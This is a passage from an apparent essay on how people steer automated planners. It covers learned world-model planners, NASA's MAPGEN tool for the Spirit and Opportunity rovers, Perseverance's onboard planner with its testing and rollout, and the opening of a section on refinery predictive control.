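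Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, tested a planner of this kind against five methods that train policies. The agent was a point moving through simple two-dimensional mazes. They gave the planner a new task without retraining it, by reversing the sign of its written cost so that it avoided a place instead of going there. The planner was the only one of the six methods that remained competitive across all their tests, which included this new task and new maze layouts.

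On the original task, with plenty of good training data, the planner reached the goal in 80% of attempts, while the policies reached it in 86% to 100%. Any of the policies would therefore have been a better choice for an operator who never changes the task.

Results with real robots are more mixed. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that two robot arms moved to the right position every time. They grasped a cup in 65% of attempts but a box in only 25%. They picked up and placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 65%. For the longer pick-and-place tasks, the operators did part of the planning by supplying three pictures in turn, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place.

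*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) explains why such planners need this help. They tend to get stuck when the way to the goal first leads away from it, and their prediction errors build up over long tasks. A value function can guide a planner through such a detour, but it has to match the current goal. A planner without a value function acts on a new goal at once, but it may be able to reach only nearby goals. The paper proposes planning at several time scales, so that a slower planner sets the intermediate goals that people had to supply for V-JEPA 2.

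Even when the goal is new and there is no V, the world model can still reflect the behaviour in its training data. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five learned world models on goals that differed from those in their training data. One training task was to push a T-shaped block into position, and the new task was to move around while avoiding the block. The training data included each position and each action, but not the combinations the new task needed, because the agent had nearly always moved toward the block when far from it.

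A model trained on pushing did poorly at avoiding. The researchers then fed the models different actions from the same position and measured how much the predictions changed. The predictions changed less where the training data mostly showed one kind of behavior. In those places, they partly reflected what the old agent would have done and depended too little on the action the planner was evaluating. The two-step model on the grid had the same fault.

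Poor vision explains only part of the failures. When the researchers gave simpler models the true positions of all the objects, planning worked as well as before on new tasks that involved only free movement. Planning got worse on tasks that involved touching or moving objects, where prediction errors were often 10 to 1,000 times larger than on the original task. The planners carried out all 25 steps of a plan before making another. An agent that replanned after every step could have corrected some of these errors.

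Several groups now correct the world model during use. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's predictions with what happened after each batch of actions, adjusts the model, and then replans. A single small adjustment per plan improved success substantially. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palafox and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) trains a second network to produce the adjustment from a few seconds of experience. The network can do this even for changed rewards, as long as the new environment belongs to a family it has trained on.

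Agents that have to relearn by ordinary training take much longer. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a model car needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to one change in how it handled, and the researchers left changes in reward for future work.

Correcting predictions during use improves them only for what the agent has tried. If the operator asks for something unfamiliar, the agent has to act on poor predictions before it can improve them. That is acceptable when a mistake means a robot nudges a block the wrong way, but not when the first mistake would injure somebody.

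## Whether people can say what they want: the MAPGEN planner for Spirit and Opportunity

Even an edit that reaches everything a planner uses helps only if operators can express what they want in a form the planner accepts. NASA engineers faced this problem daily after the rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004. They planned the rovers' days with MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator), a program that ran on Earth, whereas the later rover Perseverance has a planner on board. In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a program both build and change the plan. MAPGEN proposed schedules, and people revised and approved them before anything went to a rover.

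### One plan per Martian day

A Martian day, or sol, lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, reports that the team had 19.5 hours of each sol to turn a rover's latest data into new commands. Scientists first studied the data and requested observations. They had only rough figures for the rover's resources, and the mission encouraged them to request more than the rover could do so that no capacity was wasted.

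The operator here, an engineer called the Tactical Activity Planner, then had to fit the requests into one schedule along with engineering tasks such as heater tests. The schedule had to obey the flight rules for running the rover safely and within its resources. The operator presented it at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticized it. After they approved it, engineers turned it into commands for the rover.

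This was a replanning loop that included people and ran once a sol. The state came from the latest data, the objective was to do as much science as possible, and the flight rules were constraints. People had to correct the plan before the rover started on it. Barrett, Bass and colleagues (2009) point out in *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* that a signal took between 6 and 44 minutes to travel to a rover and back, so nobody could steer one with a joystick.

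The scientists' wishes changed from sol to sol, while the flight rules stayed much the same. Each day the lead scientist and an engineer wrote these wishes as constraints in a separate program, the Constraint Editor. NASA gives the example of three images taken an hour apart to measure changes in the atmosphere, which are useless unless the rover takes all three on time. It adds that entering such constraints without errors or omissions was very difficult. MAPGEN strictly enforced the constraints it received but could not protect a requirement that somebody had forgotten to enter.

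### A schedule with room to move

MAPGEN stored the start and end of each activity as variables linked by constraints. A plan was therefore a set of possible schedules, and the screen showed one of them.

Suppose a scientist wants three images at least 30 minutes apart, with the first no earlier than 10:00 and the last by 12:00. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the times of the images, the constraints are

$$t_1\ge 10{:}00,\qquad t_2-t_1\ge 30\text{ min},\qquad t_3-t_2\ge 30\text{ min},\qquad t_3\le 12{:}00$$

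The planner works out what each constraint implies for the other variables, which is called constraint propagation. If the third image has to happen by 12:00, the second has to happen by 11:30 and the first by 11:00. Working forward from 10:00 gives the earliest times in the same way. Any value in a variable's range is part of at least one valid schedule, but not all combinations of values are valid. So when the operator fixes one time, the planner has to recompute the other ranges, which takes little computation.

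| | First image | Second image | Third image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | 10:00–11:00 | 10:30–11:30 | 11:00–12:00 |
| Schedule on the screen | 10:15 | 10:45 | 11:15 |
| Operator drags the first image to 10:40 | 10:40 | 11:10 | 11:40 |
| Operator tries to drag it to 11:15 | 11:00 | 11:30 | 12:00 |

In the last row, the first image stops at 11:00. The developers called this a constrained move. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues contrast it with software that lets the user put an activity anywhere and reports the violation afterward. With a constrained move, the operator finds the limit while dragging and sees which other activities have to move.

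To get the first image at 11:15, someone would have to change the request, for example by moving the deadline to 12:15 or shortening the gaps to 22.5 minutes. Either edit would work immediately, but only a scientist could say which would leave the images useful, and the planner had no information about that.

Some limits came from the planner itself. A flight rule might forbid the rover to move its arm while driving, so the arm work has to come before or after the drive. MAPGEN's network of time constraints couldn't represent that choice, so the planner had to pick one order and add it as a constraint. The developers called these expedient constraints.

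Suppose arm work and a drive each take an hour, both must fit between 10:00 and 14:00, and the planner has scheduled the arm work at 10:00 and the drive at 11:00. If the operator drags the arm work later, it pushes the drive later too. The arm work can't move past 12:00, because the drive then fills the last hour. An operator who wants the arm work at 12:30, after the drive, can't put it there with a constrained move.

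A "super-move" solves this by temporarily lifting the expedient constraints. The operator can move the arm work to 12:30 while the drive stays at 11:00. Bresina and colleagues explain in an earlier draft that this is a small replanning operation. The planner removes the activity, then looks for a valid plan that puts it as close as possible to the chosen time. If it finds none, it leaves the plan unchanged. A super-move would not get the first image to 11:15, because the scientist set that limit.

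### Three levels of automation

MAPGEN kept requests that were not yet in the plan in a separate window called the hopper. Operators could move them into the plan with three commands:

| Command | What the operator chose | What the planner chose |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing beyond the existing requests, priorities and constraints | Which observations to include, and when |
| Plan selected goals | Which observations to add next | When to do them |
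| Place selected goals | One activity and a rough time for it | A valid time as close as possible to that one |

The search behind these commands favored speed over completeness. The planner limited how much effort it spent fitting in each activity, based on the activity's priority, and left out any activity that needed more. It could therefore reject an observation that a longer search would have fitted in.

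"Plan all" produced plans that were close to the best possible in the number of observations they included, yet operators rarely used it. Bresina and colleagues give two reasons. The plans had no intuitive structure, so the operator struggled to explain them at the approval meeting. They were also often worse in ways that neither the model nor the priorities captured. Scientists had views on which combinations of cuts would do the least harm, and the team cared about how energy use varied over the day and how hard a plan would be to turn into commands. The developers thought it infeasible to write down all these preferences formally and have the planner use them well.

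Operators mostly used "plan selected goals" instead, adding a few observations, looking at the result, adjusting it and adding more. The final plan was similar to the one "plan all" would have produced. Operators benefited mainly from understanding the plan and being able to change it along the way. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which helped when time ran short.

MAPGEN's operators left the score crude and supplied the missing preferences by choosing what to add next and where to put it, which is a different kind of steering from editing an objective. People who can't state a preference in advance can often recognize a plan that violates it, so this approach is easier for them. But it takes up their time on every plan, which a better objective would not.

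The evidence comes from MAPGEN's developers, who report that operators rarely used the full automation. They don't say how rarely, and they had no comparison group. Their account is fairly credible on this point, because developers have little reason to falsely report that users avoided their planner's most automated feature. It is weaker as evidence of what other operators would do. The engineers on this mission had to defend every plan to a room of experts, while someone who sends a hospital robot to a ward doesn't have to justify the route and might be happy to use full automation.

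Claims about the results deserve more caution. Ai-Chang and colleagues say that MAPGEN let engineers build plans that achieved more science in less time than they could have without it, but no second team planned the same sols without MAPGEN for comparison. Barrett and colleagues report that planning one sol's activities took up to 4 hours at first and that, five years later, planning as many as three sols often took less than 45 minutes, but they credit much of this improvement to a spreadsheet.

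In that spreadsheet, engineers drew up a "skeleton plan" with blocks such as "remote sensing" and checked whether the rover would have enough energy, often in less than 15 minutes. They could design the spreadsheet only after months of operations had shown them which blocks recurred and when they occurred relative to the communication passes. The skeleton plan showed scientists roughly how much they could ask for. Work in MAPGEN then mostly consisted of inspecting the plan, shortening or deleting some observations, and moving others earlier. So people got better at saying what they wanted partly by learning what a normal day looked like, and they expressed this in a simpler tool than the planner.

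### Keeping the rest of the plan in place

After each edit, a planner usually has many valid schedules to choose from. When the operator moved the first image to 10:40, the other two could have gone to 11:30 and 12:00 instead of 11:10 and 11:40. MAPGEN chose the schedule by a method called minimum perturbation, which keeps each activity as close as possible to where it was. Bresina and Morris (2006), in *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies*, give the procedure, which goes through the start and end times one by one:

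1. If the old time is still within the permitted range, keep it.
2. If it is now too early, use the earliest permitted time. If it is too late, use the latest.
3. Recompute the ranges of the remaining times and go on to the next one.

The same principle guided the planner when it had to choose an order for activities that could not overlap.

Stability makes a planner easier to steer because it limits the side effects of each edit. A Mars rover plan can contain hundreds of activities, and by the time the operator makes a late correction, they have checked most of them and perhaps agreed on some with the scientists. If moving one image reshuffled fifty other activities, the operator would have to check all fifty again, even if the new schedule were slightly better by the planner's score. With minimum perturbation, they only have to check the activities that the edit forced to move.

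MAPGEN kept its plans as close as possible to an old schedule, called the reference schedule, which did not have to be valid. Operators could therefore place activities roughly where they wanted them, ignoring conflicts, and have MAPGEN produce a valid plan as close as possible to that layout. This let them express timing preferences without writing them as constraints.

The method also makes a plan depend on the history of edits. Suppose the operator moves the first image to 10:40, then changes their mind and drags it back to 10:15. This does not undo the move's effect on the other two images, which stay at 11:10 and 11:40 because those times are still permitted and now belong to the reference schedule.

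Large changes are harder still. Barrett and colleagues found that the constraints between science activities made small changes "quite painless" but larger ones more painful. Moving an observation from one sol to another was possible but difficult, and people rarely asked for it because they had so little time. A planner that stays close to the current plan makes small changes easy, but it can also leave its operators with a plan they would not choose if they started again. "Plan all" let operators start again, but the resulting plan was hard to explain.

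### Why a request failed

The developers' clearest lesson was that operators needed better explanations, especially of why the planner could not do something. MAPGEN could list a minimal set of conflicting constraints, so removing any one of them would resolve the conflict. If someone insisted on 11:15 for the first image, the list would contain that time, the two 30-minute gaps and the 12:00 deadline. Operators found such lists useful when editing constraints. During planning, a list could run to hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used it, for debugging.

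The lists were long partly because each activity consisted of many smaller steps with their own constraints. The lists also included ordering decisions that the planner had made and the screen did not show.

Bresina and Morris developed a way to shorten the lists and tried it on problems from the mission. In one, the operator wanted to add a long measurement with the X-ray spectrometer on the rover's arm. The rover then had to take a second X-ray measurement and, after that, switch on the Mössbauer spectrometer, also on the arm, before a communication pass with an orbiter.

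| | Time |
|---|---|
| New X-ray measurement | 8 h 39 min |
| Second X-ray measurement | 8 h 11 min |
| Preparing the Mössbauer spectrometer before the pass | 11 min |
| Total needed | 17 h 1 min |
| Available between the start of the plan and the pass | 12 h 28 min |

The original list for this conflict had 49 links. A simplified model of the rover's activities cut it to 30, and merging the small steps within each activity left 9. Merging typically shortened the mission's original lists nearly tenfold.

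The program then turned the result into two statements. To make room for the new measurement, the second measurement would have to start at least 8 hours and 39 minutes into the plan. But it had to start by about 4 hours and 7 minutes, because the planner had put the Mössbauer spectrometer before the pass. The explanation left out most of the constraints the operator could be expected to remember and stated the hidden one.

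It also came with advice to take the Mössbauer measurement out of the plan, add the new X-ray measurement, and then put the Mössbauer measurement back. When the operator did this, the planner moved the Mössbauer measurement to after the pass, and the operator kept every observation.

The operator's request had been possible all along, but an ordering that the planner had chosen earlier for convenience blocked it. Without the explanation, the operator might reasonably have dropped the measurement, thinking the rover had no time for it. An operator who can edit the objective and every constraint may still fail to steer a planner if they can't tell which limits are real and which ones the planner added.

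Bresina and Morris did not test whether operators understood the explanations or worked faster with them, because the users were few and busy running the mission. The program didn't check its advice before giving it, and the advice could fail because of a conflict elsewhere in the plan. As a fallback, the program suggested a relaxed mode that removed all the planner's ordering decisions but still enforced the scientists' constraints.

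### Preferences and exceptions

MAPGEN's constraints could express requirements for an observation but not preferences. Scientists could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but couldn't ask for it to be as close to noon as possible. They could set a minimum gap of 30 minutes and a maximum of six hours for three atmospheric images but couldn't ask for the widest spacing that would fit.

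Operators could work around this by tightening a constraint, for instance to a window from 11:45 to 12:15, and loosening it again if the planner found no solution. Bresina and colleagues considered this too slow and too primitive. They extended the Constraint Editor so that scientists could enter preferences about times and gaps, and began adding methods to MAPGEN to find the schedule that best satisfied those preferences.

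The way scientists' preferences are combined can change which schedule ranks higher. Suppose two scientists each rate two schedules from 0 to 10. Schedule A gets 9 and 2, and schedule B gets 5 and 5. Adding the ratings puts A ahead, 11 to 10. Comparing the lowest ratings puts B ahead, 5 to 2. A third rule ranks one schedule above another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, so it ranks neither above the other. Bresina and colleagues planned to use several such rules, but somebody has to pick one. On the real mission, scientists settled such conflicts by negotiating.

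Operators also wanted to break rules temporarily. MAPGEN always kept its plan consistent, because its software could not propagate constraints through a plan that violated them. The developers designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never got the chance to build it. Barrett and colleagues explain that this mattered because mission staff sometimes formally waived a flight rule when it did not apply, or when the spacecraft was already in danger and breaking the rule would reduce the risk. An unbreakable constraint protects against careless edits but can block a sensible exception, and the same would be true of the guardrails that LeCun wants to hard-wire.

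NASA's next tools changed this arrangement. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) describes a toolkit for the Phoenix lander and the Mars Science Laboratory rover. It drew on the experience of people who had worked on MAPGEN and on a separate team's 90-day study of how the mission's staff worked. The operator could place activities almost anywhere, even where they broke the rules, and the planner listed the violations and tried to explain them. It repaired the plan only when the operator chose "Fix Violations". It then marked every activity it had moved, and the operator could undo the changes.

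SPIFe, the planning interface in that toolkit, also let users waive a violation if they gave a reason, which the program saved with the plan. According to *Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)* (Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy, 2011), users accepted violations in many cases, sometimes as a one-time exception but more often because the model or the constraints contained an error or omission. This strongly supports letting operators overrule a planner, since strict enforcement would have made them follow those mistakes. The argument is less convincing for a system without trained staff and a review before each plan, where a waiver might just be the quickest way to clear a warning. Refineries have faced a related problem, because their operators can change a controller's limits while it is running.

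The later tools only partly met another of the operators' wishes, to freeze part of a plan. MAPGEN's operators could pin particular activities so that the planner would not move them, but they also wanted to protect a whole stretch of time or a chosen group of activities. In the new toolkit, a repair could still move or remove activities, but operators could see and undo the changes. Neither account by Aghevli and colleagues lists timing preferences among the features.

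Written constraints helped planners on LADEE, a NASA spacecraft that orbited the Moon in 2013 and 2014. Bresina's *Activity Planning for a Lunar Orbital Mission* describes a planning tool built on SPIFe that handled plans with more than 1,000 activities and hundreds of user-entered constraints. Many observations had to happen at a set interval before or after the spacecraft crossed a certain point in its orbit, such as the line between the sunlit and dark sides of the Moon. The predicted crossing times kept changing as new tracking data came in. Because the scientists had tied their requests to the crossings rather than to fixed times, the planners could move the observations without asking again what each one was for. The moves sometimes created new conflicts, and then people had to shorten or delete an activity.

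## Whether people can foresee what it will do: the planner aboard Perseverance

MAPGEN's operators approved a definite schedule before anything went to a rover. Perseverance's operators stopped doing this on October 5, 2023. Since then they have sent the Mars rover looser plans, which an onboard planner turns into a schedule and revises many times a day. Nobody on Earth can step in while it does so, and an operator who misjudges what the planner will do finds out only when the next data arrive.

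Most of the evidence comes from talks and papers by the engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) who built and tested the system. They call the program on the rover the Onboard Planner and call the whole system, including the software on Earth, Simple Planner.

### From fixed times to time windows

Operators used to send Perseverance a list of commands with fixed start times. They couldn't predict exactly how long a drive or a motor's warm-up would take, so they left generous margins. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that blocks of commands on the older rover Curiosity finished more than 20% early on average. The rover then stayed awake, using power, until the next start time. Shorter margins would have wasted less power, but an activity that overran could have cancelled the one after it.

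Operators now send a plan file that lists each activity's time window, priority, expected duration and energy use, and any heating the equipment needs. The file can also contain dependencies, such as "take these images after the drive", and limits on how far the battery may run down. The planner uses this to work out when each activity starts, when to heat the equipment and when the rover sleeps. People still write the commands inside each activity. The planner does not choose routes. The drives that generative AI planned in December 2025, described in JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, were a separate trial.

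The planner has no learned value function that could go out of date, so a new window or priority fully applies as soon as the rover starts the new plan. Replanning many times a day lets the rover respond faster to conditions on Mars, but operators' corrections arrive about as often as before. In the planner's first 16 months, operators sent a new plan about every 1.7 sols.

### How the planner builds a schedule

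Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, describes a "greedy" algorithm, meaning one that settles each choice in turn without considering the later ones:

1. Take the activity with the highest priority that the planner has not yet considered.
2. Start from its time window and remove the times that would break a dependency or exceed a limit on power, energy or equipment.
3. Check that the rover can be awake and the equipment warm at the remaining times.
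4. Put the activity in a suitable place, usually the earliest, or leave it out if there is none.
5. Go on to the next activity without moving any that already have a place.

A second program carries out the schedule and checks it about once a second. If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the program starts that activity early. If the equipment is still too cold, the program delays the start, and if the delay gets too long, it hands the activity back to the planner. The planner builds a new schedule when an activity is handed back, fails, or ends much earlier or later than expected, when the rover wakes up, and otherwise about once an hour while the rover is awake. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, counted between 5 and 55 rounds of scheduling per sol, averaging about 16.

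The engineers chose this method to save computing time. About 90 tasks share the rover's 133 MHz processor, and a planning round takes six seconds on average. The method also makes the planner easier to predict, because within one round an activity's place depends only on its own constraints, the activities above it in priority and what the rover has already done. An operator who wants to know why an observation is missing can work down the list from the top, whereas a MAPGEN operator could face hundreds of conflicting constraints.

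The scheduling program on Earth uses the same underlying algorithms as the planner aboard Perseverance, so operators can see a likely schedule before they send the plan. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool, Crosscheck, that shows how the ground program built the schedule step by step and explains why an activity did not fit.

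The price of this simplicity is that the planner can miss a schedule that would fit everything in. Suppose a panorama and a laser measurement each take an hour and both need the rover's mast. The panorama may start at any time from 10:00 to 12:00, the laser only from 10:00 to 10:30, and the panorama has the higher priority. The planner puts the panorama at 10:00, finds no room for the laser and drops it, although both would fit if the panorama waited until 11:00. The operator can fix this in two ways:

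| Operator's edit | Schedule with enough power | Schedule with power for only one |
|---|---|---|
| None | Panorama at 10:00, no laser | Panorama at 10:00 |
| Give the laser the higher priority | Laser at 10:00, panorama at 11:00 | Laser at 10:00 |
| Open the panorama's window at 11:00 | Laser at 10:00, panorama at 11:00 | Panorama at 11:00 |

On a normal day the two edits produce the same schedule, but when power is low, the first keeps the laser measurement and the second keeps the panorama. An operator who looked only at the expected schedule could not tell the edits apart, just as someone who saw only the pushing agent's next push could not distinguish the three edits to that agent.

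Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) report in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that, about nine times out of ten, the rover starts an activity as early as its window allows, even if that uses more energy. This simple rule can surprise experienced operators, who might expect the rover to wait for a warmer hour and save heating energy. The team taught operators to expect early starts and wrote software that saves energy by narrowing the windows before the plan leaves Earth.

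Operators also need to know exactly how the planner interprets dependencies. Parjan and Gaines explain in *In OBP We Trust* that the mission uses dependencies to keep a plan from straying far from what its operators intended. Suppose a photograph has to follow a drive and a weather reading has to follow the photograph, but the drive overruns and leaves no time for the photograph. If the operator required the photograph to be "finished", the rover skips the weather reading too, but if the operator required it to be "finished or not scheduled", the rover still takes the reading.

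A stranger case arises when activity B requires that activity X has not been scheduled. If X is missing from the current plan and the last two, the planner treats the condition as false, so B does not run even though X hasn't been scheduled. The tools on Earth offer operators only the simpler kinds of dependency, which makes such surprises less likely.

### A release in stages

Planners had flown in space before Perseverance. In 1999 the Remote Agent experiment planned activities for the Deep Space One probe for a total of about 48 hours, and a planner called CASPER worked on the Earth Observing-1 satellite for over 12 years. Reich and Chien consider Perseverance's mission much more complex than these, and its surroundings more variable than those in orbit.

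JPL introduced the planner gradually, as Waldram (2025) describes in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*. It first controlled the rover for about half an hour, running dummy activities that moved nothing. By the third trial, it ran a whole sol of real work. In July 2023, over 150 staff took part in a seven-session training course lasting more than 10 hours. Operators began planning with windows and dependencies in August, about six weeks before the rover started to use them, so they could practice stating what they wanted while the schedule was still fixed. For roughly the first six months, every planning team included a specialist in the planner's behavior.

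In the first release, which Waldram compares to an accordion, activities could start early or late and take more or less time, but they stayed in order. Software on Earth added constraints to every plan to fix the order, keep most activities from overlapping, and limit how far each could shift. The second release, complete by May 2024, let the planner reorder activities within the operators' constraints, extend drives, and add "optional" activities if time and energy remained.

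The early restrictions made the rover's day easier to foresee but reduced the planner's benefits. Waldram says that the first release achieved many of the hoped-for energy savings but constrained plans too tightly to exploit the planner's capabilities. Once operators saw that the rover kept to its constraints, the team made lifting the restrictions its highest strategic priority.

The same thing happened with time windows. For combined requests with different windows, the software at first allowed only the times they all shared, because the team was afraid of breaking promises to scientists. If one request allowed 10:00 to 12:00 and another 11:30 to 13:00, only half an hour remained. Hazelrig and colleagues report that this felt "draconian" and that the scientists readily accepted a looser rule that should work 99% of the time.

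Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) report in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* that scientists had worried they would spend their time investigating unexpected behavior instead of doing science. The scientists kept control over how much freedom the planner had with each observation. The shortest possible window allows an activity only one start time, which makes it as predictable as under the old method but leaves the planner nothing to improve. Operators can therefore choose between predictability and flexibility for each observation.

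The team also wrote criteria for going back to fixed times, which dealt more with the people on Earth than with the rover. A ten-hour planning shift was acceptable on the first day, but the team would reassess if several one-sol plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours. It would also consider going back if the simulator left a gap in command checking, or if there were too many workarounds. To judge whether there were too many, the team multiplied each workaround's complexity by how long it would be needed, then added up the results for each role and shift. The heating criterion was the strictest. "If thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly", the mission would probably go back.

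By January 29, 2025, the planner had run 257 plans covering 429 sols, with 6,917 rounds of scheduling. No fault had forced the mission to return to fixed times, which it did only while the Sun blocked communication with Mars and during a software update. By September 25, 2025, the totals were 384 plans, 656 sols and 10,688 rounds, still with no return forced by a fault (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). A conference abstract puts the count at over 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025 (Chien, 2026, *Trusted AI on Mars*).

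The mission filed 159 anomaly reports between October 2023 and early 2025, and 25 of them concerned Simple Planner. Waldram counted anything new since the change, so the 25 include problems with tools on Earth, and staff caught far more of the problems there than on Mars. Six of the reports concerned failed activities, and Waldram attributes more than half of those to flaws in the heating data.

This is a strong record of reliability, but it is weaker evidence that people could foresee what the planner would do. Staff file a report when something goes wrong, not whenever the rover's day differs from the forecast, and none of the talks covers how often the two differed. The case also compares the planner with a fixed schedule, the most predictable kind of plan, so it can't show whether a trained policy would have been harder to foresee.

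### Checking a plan that can unfold in many ways

Under the old method, engineers could simulate the one schedule they were about to send. A flexible plan can produce many schedules, because a long drive, a cold motor or a failed activity can each lead the planner to a different one. If each of 16 rounds of scheduling in a sol had only two possible outcomes, the sol could unfold in 65,536 (2¹⁶) ways.

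The team's first idea was to simulate a large range of possible days, which Hazelrig and colleagues call "the Multiverse", and deal with the bad ones before approving the plan. In 2022, Gaines and colleagues described a prototype that ran a plan many times with random variations. It could also help operators choose priorities, which they found hard because the planner might apply the same priorities in so many different situations.

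In daily operations, the team now simulates the most likely day and reacts to problems as they come up. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that the operators' constraints usually determine how a day will go, even if a few activities happen in a different order. The way people use the rover also makes its day easier to predict. For instance, most cameras work only in daylight, and several instruments share one mast or arm and so can't run at the same time. The team also avoids plans that leave the main outcome open, so the rover won't drill a rock on a day planned for driving.

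Operators therefore steer this planner by setting limits on how the rover's day can go. They don't need to foresee exactly how it will go if every outcome within those limits is acceptable. But as with the panorama and the laser, they can't tell from simulating a day with plenty of power which observation the rover will give up when power is short.

Other safeguards protect the rover from damage if the schedule is bad. The planner can't change when the rover communicates with Earth. To run an activity or put the rover to sleep, the planner has to go through the same programs that handle commands from people, and these apply the same checks. Separate monitors track the battery, temperatures and power use. However, these safeguards contain no information about which observation a scientist would rather keep.

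The team tested the planner much more widely than it tests each plan. Reich and Chien explain that they could not test every situation, so they divided the planner's behavior into separate abilities, such as heating and recovering from a failed activity, and wrote 182 test cases, which led to 59 problem reports. The team dropped formal testing with random variations because it could use about 500 sols of real plans and measurements instead. Reich and Chien say that such testing would have been critical if the planner had been in control from landing, so a new machine with no operating history could not safely skip it.

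The daily simulation runs on modules of the real flight software, but Connell and colleagues list several ways it differs from the rover. It has to use predicted temperatures and battery charge, and the events that trigger a new schedule can differ. After each plan, another program reconstructs what the rover did and when. Engineers can also rerun the planner's decisions on Earth using the conditions it faced on Mars. They can therefore explain a surprise even if they could not have predicted it, and use the explanation to write a better constraint next time.

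### When heating takes longer than expected

Heating caused the most difficulty. The rover has to warm its motors and some of its instruments before use, and how long this takes depends on the time of day, the weather and what else has been running. Hazelrig and colleagues write that users cannot see the workarounds in the planner's heating software, so the rover sometimes seems to disobey the laws of physics.

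The engineers call an activity brittle if a small delay can cause the rover to drop it. Suppose an observation may start between 10:00 and 10:10, and the planner schedules heating to finish at 10:00. If heating takes 15 minutes longer, the equipment is ready too late and the rover drops the observation. At first, operators had to spot such cases and adjust the plan by hand, which was tedious and required detailed knowledge of the flight software. The planning tool now looks for heated activities with less than 15 minutes of slack and adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. In the example, the equipment would be warm at about 9:55 despite the delay. The earlier start uses more energy because the rover wakes sooner and has to keep the equipment warm for longer.

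A wide time window can absorb a delay that the operators did not foresee. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cold day, sol 1250, when part of the rover's arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than any model or past experience suggested. Under the old method, the first arm movement would have failed. Instead, the planner waited, and the operators had left enough room in that activity and all the later ones for the whole day's work to go ahead, including a drive. This saved two planning cycles of recovery.

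### Working around a mistaken power model

The planner saved a lot of energy, mostly by letting the rover sleep sooner and heat its equipment less. Verma and colleagues, who operate the rover and include a member of the planner team, estimate that the first year's savings equaled about 10% of the output of the rover's nuclear generator. When attempts to collect a rock sample failed on sols 942 and 947, the planner cancelled the remaining heating and let the rover sleep, saving nearly 40% of a full battery charge each time. The third attempt succeeded, and the same weekend plan had room for a drive of more than 300 meters.

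But the rover wasted about half of the energy it saved. The battery was often nearly full, so the planner kept the computer awake to use up the surplus. The wasted energy was more than twice what the rover used for driving in the same period.

The main cause was the pessimistic model that operators on Earth use to predict battery charge. They have to show that a plan won't run the battery too low, and the model often predicted that the charge would fall to the permitted minimum. The lowest charge the rover reached in that year was more than 12% above that minimum. Of 45 three-sol weekend plans, 35 ended with the battery over 90% full. As of March 2025, Hazelrig and colleagues said that the mission was using three different power models and had not reconciled them.

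Operators found they could get around the ground model by marking an observation as "optional" when the model left no room for it, expecting the rover to have enough energy after all. The model doesn't count optional activities, because the rover runs them only if it has energy to spare. Hazelrig and colleagues describe this under the heading "Lie". Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the number of activities. In one case the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

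The workaround is fairly safe, because the rover checks its actual battery charge before it starts an optional activity. But it makes the "optional" label ambiguous. The label should mean that scientists can do without an observation, but it now also covers observations that they want and the ground model would reject. A newcomer who took it literally would misread the plan, and when energy really is short, the planner cannot tell the two kinds apart from the label. Operators can use the workaround sensibly only if they know that the ground model's predictions are too pessimistic, that the model ignores optional activities and that the rover checks the battery itself.

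Connell and colleagues say that agreeing on the new process and earning people's trust were often harder than developing the software. Some of that trust now depends on habits like this one, which would need to change if someone corrected the power model. Verma and colleagues hope to rely less on the model by letting drives continue until measurements on Mars show that the battery has reached its limit. They estimate that the rover could then cover well over a kilometer in a weekend.

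## What happens when operators steer by constraints: predictive control in refineries

Refinery operators can correct a replanning agent much sooner than Perseverance's operators can, because the predictive controllers on refinery units replan about once a minute and a changed limit takes effect almost at once. Companies have installed thousands of these controllers over several decades, and their use has shown that a fast correction can still have the wrong effect. Operators often tighten the limits until the controller has little left to decide, or they switch it off.

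### A planner in two stages

Much of the evidence comes from fluid catalytic cracking units, which break heavy oil into gasoline and other light products. Hot powdered catalyst mixes with the oil in a vertical pipe called the riser. A second vessel, the regenerator, then burns carbon off the catalyst so the unit can reuse it.

The controller adjusts the unit's manipulated variables, such as the feed rate, to keep the controlled variables, such as the temperature inside a column, between limits. It also measures feedforward variables, which are disturbances it can't change, such as the outdoor temperature. At the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia, the cracking unit's controller has 44 manipulated and feedforward variables and 64 controlled variables. Each variable has a measurement, a target and two limits, so Elnawawi and colleagues count more than 400 trends that an engineer may have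 to check when something goes wrong.

Planning has two stages:

1. A linear program, which is an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear, finds the most profitable values at which the unit could settle within its limits.
2. MPC plans how to move the unit to those values smoothly.

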